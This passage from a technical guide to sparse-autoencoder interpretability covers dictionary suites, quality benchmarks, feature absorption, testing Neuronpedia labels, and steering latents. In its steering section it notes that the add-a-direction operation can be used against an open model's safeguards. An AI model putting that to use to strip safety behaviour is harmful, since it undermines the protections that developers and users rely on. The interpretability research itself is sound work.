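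The available settings depend on the layer. Every layer has dictionaries with 16k and 256k latents, at target L0s of 10 and 100. Four layers per model, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, also have a 64k width and target L0s of 10, 50 and 150. In Gemma 3 4B, these are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. Residual stream dictionaries at these four layers also come in a 1m width, which is a little over a million latents. Each model also has a crosscoder that covers its four layers together.

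The dictionaries for the chat models started as copies of the base ones. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public collections, had the chat models answer them, and continued training the dictionaries on the resulting activations. One reason to want this is that Arditi and Chen found fewer misalignment-related latents in a dictionary trained without chat text, as described in the previous section. Starting from the base dictionaries also lets a user compare the same latent before and after the chat training.

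At Gemma 3 4B's hidden size of 2,560, the two matrices of the narrowest and widest SAEs come to

2 × 16,384 × 2,560 ≈ 84 million parameters

2 × 1,048,576 × 2,560 ≈ 5.4 billion parameters

The biases and thresholds add less than 0.1%. The widest dictionary, which describes one point in one layer, is larger than the 4-billion-parameter model it was made for.

McDougall and colleagues say the whole effort involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. Presumably nearly all the data was saved activations, enough for about 21 trillion tokens at one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Saving activations makes sense when dozens of dictionaries will be trained on them.

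Training a single narrow dictionary takes much less compute. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and running a model takes about two. Running a 4-billion-parameter model on half a billion tokens takes 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, and training the narrow, 84-million-parameter dictionary on the same tokens takes a sixteenth of that. Training the million-latent dictionary would take about four times as many operations as running the model. A student with one good GPU could reasonably train the narrow dictionary, but not the whole suite.

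### Qwen-Scope and the smaller releases

The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models: five from the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3 families with ordinary MLPs, and two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP weights on each token. Each model has two groups of SAEs, and each group has one residual-stream SAE per layer, for a total of 14 groups and 544 SAEs. All use TopK with K set to 50 or 100, and their widths range from 32K to 128K. Alibaba Cloud says they were trained on 0.5 billion tokens sampled from the models' own pretraining text, which outsiders don't have.

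This suite is simpler than Gemma Scope 2 and supports fewer kinds of question. It has no transcoders and no dictionaries for attention or MLP outputs. Only the Qwen3.5-27B dictionaries were trained on a chat model, so anyone studying how Qwen3-8B answers users has to apply a dictionary trained on the base model to the chat model. For the two mixture-of-experts models, K, the number of active latents, is 50 in the 32K dictionaries and 100 in the 128K ones. If something new appears in the wider dictionary, a user can't tell whether the extra width or the higher K produced it.

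The Qwen team also left activations with extremely large norms out of the training data. These were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a text. It's sensible to ignore the first token when using those dictionaries, since they had little or no training on such activations.

Several smaller releases are worth knowing about because of the models they cover.

| Dictionaries | Model | Reason to use them |
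|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, base version | Every layer of a widely used model |
| Goodfire's SAE | Llama 3.3 70B, chat version | A much larger model than most public dictionaries cover |
| gpt-oss set | gpt-oss 20B | A model that writes out its reasoning before answering |
| Olmo 3 sets | Olmo 3 7B and 32B | Public training text and checkpoints |
| Gemma 4 set, by an outside researcher | Gemma 4 | A newer Gemma than Google's own suites cover |

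### Measuring how good a dictionary is

The most common measure is variance explained:

1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. A dictionary that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Some papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 1 minus this score.

A few huge activations can distort variance explained. Suppose the first of 1,024 tokens has an activation 100 times as long as each of the others. It accounts for about 91% of the total squared length, so a dictionary that reconstructs it perfectly and explains only 70% of the variance in the rest would score about 97%. McDougall and colleagues leave out start-of-text and other special tokens when they compute variance explained, but not everyone does, so it isn't safe to compare the figure across papers.

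Another test is to replace the activation with its reconstruction while the model is running and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. McDougall and colleagues report the rise in the model's loss directly. Others convert it into a score called loss recovered, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define as

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Loss recovered is (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H_orig), where H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ is its loss with the activation set to zero. This metric can make a mediocre dictionary look very good, because setting a whole layer's activation to zero usually ruins the model's predictions. If the loss is normally 2.5, 2.6 with the reconstruction, and 10 with zeros, loss recovered is 98.7%. But the 0.1 rise in loss raises perplexity by more than 10%, a noticeable loss of ability.

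The Gemma Scope 2 evaluation used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens, and McDougall and colleagues plot reconstruction quality against L0. Residual-stream dictionaries consistently raised the model's loss more than those for attention and MLP outputs, although all three left roughly the same fraction of variance unexplained. This makes sense because the residual stream carries everything the earlier layers have written to it, so an error there affects all of that information. Higher L0s and greater widths improved reconstruction but had no significant effect on an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can describe a latent and then use the description to predict which texts activate it. Latents that fired often scored slightly worse.

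A feature dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly and still explain nothing, so good reconstruction is not enough reason to choose one. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of a dictionary with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1, which could have a separate latent for every activation the model ever produces. They therefore put together eight tests and ran them on more than 200 SAEs, mostly trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M.

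*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tests six measures from the SAEBench suite, including a newer version of one of them. Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, scored the same dictionary five times with different random seeds, tracked scores as dictionaries trained, and, where possible, compared scores with the ground truth on synthetic data.

| Test | What it measures | Result of Chanin's audit |
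|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text with the reconstruction in place | Not one of the six |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a written description predicts when a latent fires | Repeatable, but can't separate similar dictionaries |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents are enough to recognise a labelled concept | Newer version, with 113 datasets instead of 5, is the most reliable test |
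| RAVEL | Whether one can move Paris to Japan and leave its language French | One of its scores is repeatable and separates similar dictionaries a little |
| Feature absorption | Whether a latent misses cases that it should cover | Not audited |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes biology knowledge and little else | Not audited |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting latents removes a bias, such as gender in a classifier of professions | Should not be used |
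| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the latents for one class leaves other classes alone | Should not be used |

The last two tests have serious problems. When the 500 most relevant latents were deleted, both tests gave dictionaries lower scores the longer the dictionaries had trained. On synthetic data, Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the true features, and spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. Even the better tests are poor at detecting small differences. Across four similar designs, each trained with three seeds, only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the designs, and four of those seven were plain reconstruction measures.

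This weakens some of SAEBench's results more than others. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between tests, which doesn't depend on any single test. They also found that most scores had nearly levelled off after 50 million tokens of a 500-million-token run, which suggests that Qwen-Scope's 500 million tokens are probably enough for its narrower dictionaries. They may not be enough for rare latents in the wide ones, since a latent that fires once in a million tokens would fire only 500 times in training. A benchmark can help a user rule out bad dictionaries, but it is little help in choosing among good ones.

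### Splitting and absorption

Wider dictionaries reconstruct better, but a general latent often splits into more specific ones as width grows. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that track the first letter of a word in the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries. In one layer-0 dictionary, latent 7112 tracked words starting with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 tracked words starting with an uppercase "L". This is called feature splitting, and it's mostly harmless because both latents are easy to find and a user can add them together.

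Feature absorption is worse because a latent's example texts don't reveal it. In a layer-3 dictionary, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S and fired on most of them, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to forms of "short", fired instead. Its direction pointed about a fifth as much towards "starts with S" as latent 6510's did, but it was about five times as active, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

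Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model relied on the "starts with S" part of latent 1085's direction to spell "short". Removing the latent strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After they took the "starts with S" part out of the latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption happens because it makes the dictionary sparser without making it less accurate. Without absorption, "short" activates two latents, one for the word and one for its first letter. If the "short" latent also includes the S direction, it can reconstruct the activation equally well on its own. In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues had a general feature occur in 25% of examples and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. Separate latents would average 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active per example. With absorption, the general latent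 fires only on the 20% of examples where the specific feature is absent, so the average falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The SAE learned the version with absorption.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more in wider and sparser dictionaries. This is a problem when using a latent as a detector. A latent for deceptive text could look perfect in a catalogue, which shows texts where it fires, and still fail to fire on particular kinds of deception that have their own latents.

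Matryoshka training, named after the nesting dolls, tries to prevent this by making the early latents do the job on their own. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put 65,536 latents in a fixed order and add up five reconstruction errors:

Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², for m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m latents. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and "short" comes later. The smallest reconstruction can't use the "short" latent, so if "starts with S" stays silent on that word, the error goes up. Once it does fire, the "short" latent has no need to include the S direction.

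In tests on Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 with Matryoshka training and 0.49 with an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. The Matryoshka dictionary needed one latent per first letter, on average, and the ordinary one needed three. Matryoshka training lowered variance explained from 72% to 70% and took about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues also report large gains on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, but those are the two tests that failed the later audit. The absorption result is better evidence, although it covers only first letters.

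The loss does nothing to stop absorption between two latents in the same block, such as two of the first 2,048. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the method doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs. Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, and McDougall and colleagues say in their announcement that it resolves certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope. But their technical paper lists whether it helps with feature splitting as an open problem. The Qwen-Scope paper describes ordinary TopK training with no nested loss, so absorption is probably more common in Qwen-Scope.

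### Picking a dictionary for a question

Suppose the question is whether Gemma 3 4B, when it reads an email for a user, represents the email as a scam.

1. **Match the model.** The question is about a chat assistant, so use the dictionaries for the chat version. For text completion, use the base ones.

2. **Pick the site.** The residual stream is the natural place to look for what the model represents. If the question were how an MLP works out that an email is a scam, a transcoder would suit it better, and for what attention brings in from earlier in the email, the attention-output dictionaries.

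3. **Start with the middle layers.** McDougall and colleagues recommend the four-layer sets unless the user is tracing a full circuit, so layers 17 and 22 are a reasonable start. (The sample code on the download page for this model names layer 12, which isn't one of the four that the paper lists, so it may not load as written.) The token position matters as well. Chanin and colleagues found that after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, attention had already copied a word's first letter to the position where the model gives its answer. Changing the activation at the word itself then had little effect. For an email, it's worth checking both the suspicious phrases and the last token before the reply.

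4. **Pick a moderate width.** McDougall and colleagues suggest 64k or 256k. If there is no latent for scams, try a wider dictionary. If there are separate latents for fake prizes, fake invoices and foreign princes but none for scams in general, try a narrower one. In a Matryoshka dictionary, latents with low numbers tend to fire more often, so they are a good place to look for a general one.

5. **Pick a medium L0.** McDougall and colleagues recommend their "medium" setting, which is 30 to 60. In the first-letter tests on Gemma 2 2B, the cleanest latents came from L0s of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. An L0 near 50 therefore fits most of the advice. Very low L0s tended to give latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many cases, and high L0s gave the opposite.

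6. **Compare a few candidates on labelled examples.** Collect 400 emails, half of them scams. For each dictionary, use 200 of them to find the single latent that best separates scams from ordinary mail, and score that latent on the other 200. Using the same emails for both steps would flatter the result, because among 64,000 latents some will fit any small sample by luck. At an accuracy of around 80%, the standard error is about 3 points, so a gap of 2 or 3 points between dictionaries is no reason to prefer one.

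7. **Read the misses.** If the latent fires on most scams but never on fake invoices, look at which latents do fire on those. One that is specific to invoices may have absorbed the general property. Adding it to the detector may be enough, and if there are many such gaps, a narrower dictionary or a higher L0 is worth trying.

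## Finding an entry in a public catalogue and testing its label

Neuronpedia hosts all the dictionary suites compared in the last section, and anyone can browse them for free. In October 2026, Neuronpedia said it held more than five terabytes of activations, labels and other data, and that its search covered 50 million latents and other vectors. The 50 million figure may be out of date, because Chanin, Hanna and colleagues had already announced more than 64 million browsable latents for Gemma 3 alone in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (2026). As of November 2026, Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million MLP neurons from 10 models, over 36,000 attention heads from 37 models, and tools for steering models and drawing attribution graphs.

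Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, using data and code from OpenAI. He soon turned it into a role-playing game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game served only one narrow research question. In early 2024 Lin closed it, on the advice of the researcher Joseph Bloom, and began hosting dictionaries for other people's research. The site had about 600,000 latent pages at that point, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024). A year later Lin published the site's code along with 4 TB of data on 11 models.

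Neuronpedia and SAELens, a library for training dictionaries, are now both part of Decode Research. Neuronpedia's other backers include Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic, which also supplies some of the research the site hosts.

### What an entry shows

Latent 1566 in a layer-20 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B is a useful entry to read closely, because four language models have labelled it and they don't agree. Neuronpedia shows these labels:

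| Label | Written by |
|---|---|
| references to the "Golden Gate" landmark in San Francisco | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| references to the term "Golden," particularly in contexts related to awards and achievements | GPT-4o mini |
| "Golden" followed by sports teams or awards | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Golden + award/entity name | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |

All four mention the word "Golden", but the first would send a reader looking for a bridge and the others for prizes.

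**Top-activating texts.** Most of an entry is a list of the texts on which the latent fired hardest, with its strength at each token. The reader has to work out which aspect of the text matters. For example, Neuronpedia's entry for a latent in layer 0 of the same model includes the text "study population was non-consecutively included". One labelling model labelled the latent "science/tech" and another labelled it "con". The second label is more plausible, since a layer-0 latent can draw on very little context. Checking which token the latent fired on would be the quickest way to test this.

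**Activation density** is the share of tokens on which the latent fires. For latent 1566 it is 0.053%. Neuronpedia computed the entry from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens, so the latent fired on roughly 2,500 of them. Some Neuronpedia entries are based on far fewer firings. A latent for the word "dashboard" in Gemma 2 9B has a density of 0.003% in 3.1 million tokens, or about a hundred firings at most.

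The site finds a latent's **promoted and suppressed tokens** by multiplying its decoder direction by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. The latent directly promotes the tokens with the highest results and suppresses those with the lowest. The calculation uses no example text, so it gives partly independent evidence about a label. However, it skips the later layers, so it misses any other effects the latent has through them.

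The readable tokens that latent 1566 promotes are "rod", "retriever" and the Arabic for "gate". Each makes sense after "golden", as in goldenrod, golden retriever and Golden Gate. None is an award or a sports team, although three of the four labels mention awards. The other promoted tokens are fragments of code and unrelated foreign words. There is little to learn from the suppressed tokens, such as "responsable" and "cerca", which have no obvious pattern and scores only about half as large.

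These lists often show what comes after the text that activates a latent. For example, a GPT-2 latent that Neuronpedia labels as the word "search" promotes "frantically", "diligently", "unsuccessfully" and "vain". The scores are only comparable within one dictionary. The top score is 0.85 for the "Golden" latent and 53.25 for a cleaning-related latent in Qwen3-1.7B, mostly because the two dictionaries use different scales.

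**Nearest neighbours.** The page also lists the latents whose directions have the highest cosine similarity to this one. Neighbours in the same dictionary can reveal feature splitting, such as a separate latent for golden hair. Similar latents also occur in other layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one latent in layer 3 and another in layer 12 both promote "density" and "densities". They also share four of their ten most suppressed tokens, including "Swin" and "falcon", which are unrelated to density. That is a good sign that the two directions overlap, though their cosine similarity would be a more direct check.

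### Two ways to search

A label search compares a query with the text of the labels and returns those closest in meaning, so it depends on the right latent having an accurate label. A search by inference runs the user's text through the model and returns the latents that fired most strongly on it. This method doesn't use labels to find latents, but it returns latents for every aspect of the text, including its grammar and punctuation.

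A bad label can therefore hide a latent from a label search but not from a search that runs text through the model. A GPT-2 latent on Neuronpedia is labelled "JavaScript code snippets for creating image galleries", but the tokens it promotes most include "2017", "UK" and "Corbyn". A label search for JavaScript could return it, and one for British politics probably wouldn't. If the latent does respond to political news, running a news article through the model would find it. The entry has no score for its label, so there is no quick way to tell whether the label is accurate.

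Searching by inference, by contrast, returns too much. The example in Neuronpedia's documentation is a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*. When the user restricts the ranking to the words of the title, the first result is a latent that fires on "Great", which is no use to someone looking for how the model represents the novel.

A newer version of this search shows the top latents at each token. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) explains that users can hide the start-of-text token, whose huge activations obscure the other results, and set a maximum density to remove latents that fire on nearly everything. The density limit can also hide a general latent that the user wants. Lin had to raise the limit to find a latent for words starting with "z", because it fires much more often than a latent for "zebra". This search covers only one dictionary at a time.

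Neither search works for every model. Searching by inference requires Neuronpedia to run the model on its own hardware, which was not enabled for *gemma-3-1b* in May 2026, according to its Neuronpedia page. A label search can cover many models at once, but it then returns many near-duplicates. The GPT-2 "search" latent above is in layer 8, and others with almost the same label are in layer 0 of GPT-2 and in Pythia, so a label alone doesn't identify an entry.

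For the scam-email question in the last section, it makes sense to use both methods. The first is to search the labels for "scam", "phishing" and "fraud". The second is to run a scam email and a genuine email about the same subject through the model, and keep the latents that fire only on the scam email. Any latent that both methods find is a good candidate for testing.

### How language models write and score labels

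Most labels follow a method that OpenAI published in 2023 for neurons. A language model reads some texts with the activation at each token and writes a short explanation. A second model receives only the explanation and some text, and estimates the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the estimates and the real activations.

The correlation depends mostly on strong activations. Suppose a latent's real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulation gives 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, even though the explanation missed one of the two tokens on which the latent fired. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* describes similar scores produced by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for some entries, on a scale up to 100.

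The original method also gives the labelling model too little information. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives two examples from Gemma 2 2B. The original method described one latent as a mixture of locations, political words and code. When Lin's new method added the tokens the latent promotes, which were all cities, the label became "cities". The other latent fired just before the number 8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the original method, labelled it "citation numbers" because it based the label on the tokens where the latent fired. The new method also lists the tokens that come next, and it produced the label "say 8". Lin expects the new method to do worse on subtle patterns spread over longer texts, though he hadn't found a case.

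A later method on Neuronpedia gives the labelling model 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the top ten promoted tokens, and leaves more to the model's judgement. The site lists 20 recent labels from this method, all for one Gemma 3 27B transcoder, and they vary greatly in quality. "Browser developer tools" fits its example text, which mentions React DevTools. Another label is just the letter "M". A third contains hundreds of words of the labelling model's working but no final answer.

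Developers use cheap labelling models because there are so many latents to label. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or around $200,000 with earlier methods. At the same rates, labelling the 64 million latents for Gemma 3 would cost about $55,000 with Llama and $8.5 million with the earlier methods.

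EleutherAI's pipeline, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe, also made scoring cheaper. Two of its scores replace the estimated activations with yes-or-no questions:

- In *detection*, a model reads the label and a set of texts, and says which texts activate the latent.
- In *fuzzing*, the texts have some tokens highlighted, and the model says whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it.

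Suppose a latent fires on "Globe" in "She won a Golden Globe", and its label is "the word Golden in award names". The label would probably score high on detection, because texts about the Golden Globes do activate the latent. Fuzzing would reveal the mistake, because the highlighted token is "Globe" rather than "Golden".

Paulo and colleagues introduced five scoring methods. One of them, intervention scoring, tests a label against the effect of changing the latent on the model's output, and it identifies latents that the other methods miss. In their large-scale comparison, latents were much more interpretable than neurons, even when they kept only the most active neurons at each token. This is a reason to prefer dictionary entries to neuron entries on average, but any particular label may still be unreliable.

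The choice of silent texts matters as much as the scoring method. If they are random, a vague label can get nearly full marks. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a harder test, which takes the ten latents with the most similar labels and has a model pick from four texts the one that belongs to the right latent. Guessing would give 25%. Goodfire had Claude write the labels from texts at every level of activation, but they were still wrong for latents that fire on punctuation and special tokens, because Claude described the token instead of what the model had stored there. Goodfire says many of the most influential latents are of this kind.

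Newer work hasn't removed the need to test labels. Chanin's 2026 audit showed that automated scores can't separate similar dictionaries. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) tried generating labels with a model that Anthropic trained to translate activations into English. They gave it the directions of individual latents, and it sometimes produced reasonable descriptions. They call the experiment "super unscientific" and say they don't know why it works. They also scored ordinary labels by how closely their meaning matched these descriptions. This kind of score only measures agreement, so it will be high even when the label and the description are wrong in the same way.

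### Testing one label

To test a label properly, a user needs to measure both how often the latent fires on tokens that fit the label and how often the tokens it fires on fit the label. The first rate is low if the label is too broad, and the second is low if it is too narrow. For example, one Gemma 2 2B latent on Neuronpedia has the labels "locations and geographical references" and "mountains". If it fires only on mountains, every token it fires on fits the broader label, but it doesn't fire on most of the tokens that fit that label.

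The procedure below uses the "Golden" latent.

1. Write the label as a claim that could turn out to be false, including which token should fire. "Something about gold" is too vague. "Fires on the word 'Golden' when it is part of the name of an award or team" is specific enough.

2. Collect weak activations as well as strong ones. At a density of 0.053%, two million tokens of fresh text should give about a thousand firings. Divide them into five bands by strength and read 20 from each. The strongest examples can come from an unrepresentative corner of the data. Two of the labels for a place-name latent in Gemma 2 9B on Neuronpedia single out Illinois, but the latent promotes "Aberdeen", "Darlington" and the Japanese for Yamagata.

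3. Write texts on which the competing labels disagree, including near misses that should leave the latent silent.

| Text | "Golden Gate" landmark | "Golden" with awards or teams | Any use of "golden" |
|---|---|---|---|
| We drove over the Golden Gate Bridge | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| She won a Golden Globe | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| Our golden retriever is asleep | Silent | Silent | Fires |
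| She won a gold medal | Silent | Silent | Silent |

4. Write several versions of each row and run them through the model. An entry's test box is enough for a few texts, and the programming interface is better for hundreds. Put some ordinary words before the important one, because the first token of a text often has unusual activations.

5. Run ordinary text through the model and find every token that fits the label, whether or not the latent fired there. For this latent a text search for "golden" will do most of the work. The share that fired answers the first question, and the firings from step 2 answer the second. The five bands won't contain equal numbers of firings, so it's best to report them separately or weight them by size.

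When testing a label, it is easy to leave out near misses, which are inputs that resemble the label's examples but don't fit it. Lin tested the "starts with z" latent on 427 words from a Scrabble list, and all of them activated it. This is strong evidence against feature absorption for this letter, but he didn't report results for words starting with other letters. Scrabble words starting with "z" are mostly rare, so a latent for rare words might also have activated on all of them. Testing a few hundred rare words starting with "s" or "x" would have shown whether the latent responds to the letter or to rarity.

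Step 5 needs ordinary text because latents are silent nearly all the time. Take an illustrative latent that is active on 0.1% of tokens, and a label with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In other words, someone using the label correctly predicts 95% of the tokens where the latent fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. A million tokens would then divide up like this:

| | Latent fires | Latent silent |
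|---|---|---|
| Label predicts firing | 950 | 49,950 |
| Label predicts silence | 50 | 949,050 |

The label predicts firing 50,900 times and is right 950 times, or about 1.9%. In general, with sensitivity s, specificity t and density p, the share of such predictions that are right is

sp / (sp + (1 − t)(1 − p))

On a test set in which half the tokens activated the latent, 95% of the same label's positive predictions would be correct. At the density of the "Golden" latent, the same sensitivity and specificity would give only about 1%. Improving sensitivity hardly helps, because the latent fires so rarely. Specificity matters much more, and for the illustrative latent, raising it to 99.9% increases the share of correct positive predictions from 1.9% to 49%.

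Real labels often do much better than this example. Hardly anyone would apply the label "the word 'Golden'" to 5% of ordinary tokens. The danger is greater with abstract labels such as "deception" or "uncertainty", because many passages fit them loosely. Weak firings add little to the residual stream, so someone who mainly wants to know a latent's effect on the output might reasonably weight each firing by its strength. Even so, anyone reporting a label that fits only the strongest tenth of firings should say so.

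### Keeping a result reproducible

Neuronpedia identifies each entry by model, dictionary and index, so the "Golden" latent is gemma-2-2b@20-gemmascope-res-16k:1566. The configuration is also worth copying because it gives the dictionary's full name, which for this entry ends in "average_l0_71". Google trained several dictionaries of the same width for the same layer, and latent 1566 in one with a different L0 would be unrelated.

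The layer number can also mislead. The GPT-2 entry for "search" belongs to the residual stream as it *enters* block 8, and the "Golden" entry to the stream as it *leaves* block 20. A complete record therefore has the model version, the dictionary's full name, the hook, the index, the test texts and the activations. It also includes the software version, because Lin's team found errors in other tools.

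Labels need a date and the name of the model that wrote them, because users can add new ones at any time. Some entries lack this information. For example, Neuronpedia lists both the method and the model behind the label *say "cleaning"* as "unknown". The site saves the results of searches by inference, so links to them will keep working, but it doesn't save one-off tests of a single latent, so users have to record those themselves.

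For more than a handful of latents, it's better to download the data than to request entries one by one. Neuronpedia offers complete files for some dictionaries and can usually prepare others within 48 hours, according to its *API and Exports* page. Users can also run their own copy of the site. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the code under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. A local copy runs only one model at a time, which is enough to repeat a test of one latent.

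Goodfire's catalogue shows what can happen without such copies. In September 2024 the company launched a website where people could chat with Llama 3 8B, see which latents were active and change them. By February 2026 it had added a notice to its announcement that the interface and API were deprecated. The article describing the method is still online, but a researcher who had recorded only a latent's number and label from the site would have no way to look it up again, and any script that relied on the service would need rewriting. A researcher with a copy of the dictionary and the Llama weights could recompute the activations and write new labels, but one without the dictionary would have to train another, and its latents wouldn't match the old numbers.

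Hosting the same dictionary in more than one place reduces this risk. Neuronpedia still lists Goodfire's dictionary for a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, so people can still study it. Neuronpedia was active in autumn 2026, and its blog, *The Residual Stream*, had a new post on 15 October. But it depends on grants and donated support, so it is safer for anyone whose results rely on its entries to keep their own copy of the data.

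## Changing activations and measuring the effect

A label based on example texts describes when a latent fires, but not how its firing affects what the model does. A latent could fire on every mention of a prize, yet what it adds to the residual stream might have no effect on later layers, or might affect only which earlier words they attend to. To find out, a researcher changes only that latent's activation while the model is running and looks at how the output changes.

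*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) points out that a latent has two directions, one that the encoder reads and one that the decoder writes, and that either can be meaningful without the other. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) similarly distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in the model's input text, from output features, which affect its output in a way a person can understand. Most catalogue labels are based on the input side.

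To test how latents affect the output, Liu and Deng picked latents whose ten most promoted tokens had a clear theme, such as freezing and refrigeration. They ablated 100 of these per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on the prompt that activated it most. For each one, they also ablated a comparison latent of matched size that fired at the same position but had no such theme. The themed latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change in a token's score was between 0.8 and 7.1 for themed latents and between 0.02 and 0.13 for comparison latents. But only about a quarter of the Gemma 2 latents met the criteria for a theme, and almost none did in Llama's early layers. For the rest, the promoted tokens are a poor guide to what the latent does.

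### Adding, clamping and ablating

Let x be the activation at one token, d a direction of length 1, and α the strength. The simplest intervention adds the direction:

x′ = x + αd

The direction can come from a dictionary or from anywhere else, and people can use the same operation against an open model's safeguards. Clamping does need a dictionary, because it sets latent i to a fixed value c. The researcher encodes x, replaces the latent's activation fᵢ with c, decodes, and adds back the reconstruction error e = x − x̂. Everything except latent i cancels out, which leaves

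x′ = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

Ablating a latent means clamping it to zero:

x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ

Without the error term, the model would receive the dictionary's reconstruction instead of its own activation, so the output could change even if the latent had no effect on it.

The three-colour dictionary from earlier is small enough to work through by hand. For x = (1.2, 0.2), only the red latent was active, with an activation of 1. The reconstruction was (1, 0) and the error was (0.2, 0.2).

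| Operation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add green with α = 2 | (1.2, 0.2) + 2 × (−0.5, 0.866) | (0.2, 1.93) |
| Clamp red to 3 | (1.2, 0.2) + (3 − 1) × (1, 0) | (3.2, 0.2) |
| Ablate red, keeping the error | (1.2, 0.2) − 1 × (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| Ablate red, dropping the error | (1, 0) − 1 × (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Remove everything along red | (1.2, 0.2) − 1.2 × (1, 0) | (0, 0.2) |

Adding green has the side effect of switching off red. Green's arrow points partly away from red's, so encoding the new vector gives 1.37 for green and 0 for red. Directions in a real dictionary overlap far less than three arrows in a plane, but there are thousands of them and α is often large, so adding one feature can still change others.

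Adding and clamping also differ in how much they change each token's activations. Adding makes the same change at every token, while clamping sets the latent to the same value at every token, so the change is largest where the latent was inactive.

### Setting up the test

Suppose a researcher has found a latent in Gemma 3 4B that fires on scam emails. If the model uses the latent to recognise scams, raising its activation on genuine emails should make the model warn the user more often, and ablating it on scam emails should make warnings less frequent. It's best to write down both predictions before running anything, because almost any change in the output can look meaningful afterwards.

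The strength needs a reference scale, because activations can be many times larger in one layer than in another. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) scaled α to the average length of the residual stream at the layer being changed. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used multiples of the largest activation that Neuronpedia lists for the latent. By the first measure, adding green with α = 2 was a very large intervention, because the original vector was only 1.22 long.

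No single strength is right for every latent, so researchers try a range. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths and found that, for every steering method, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the user's instruction. In the earlier layers they tested, as the strength increased, the target concept first became more prominent and then less so. Researchers should therefore choose the strength on one set of prompts and report results on another.

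The damage should be measured along with the intended effect. Wu and colleagues had a language model rate each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept, then took the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and any zero makes the score zero. For the scam latent, one could also check whether the model still summarises emails correctly and answers ordinary questions.

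Finally, the researcher repeats the test with random directions of the same length. If the latent raises the warning rate from 4% to 60% and random directions leave it near 4%, the direction matters. If random directions raise it to 40%, the change is probably just disrupting the model. Random directions are a fairly weak control, though, because they hardly overlap with the directions the model uses. Another active latent of the same size, as in Liu and Deng's experiment, is a stricter control.

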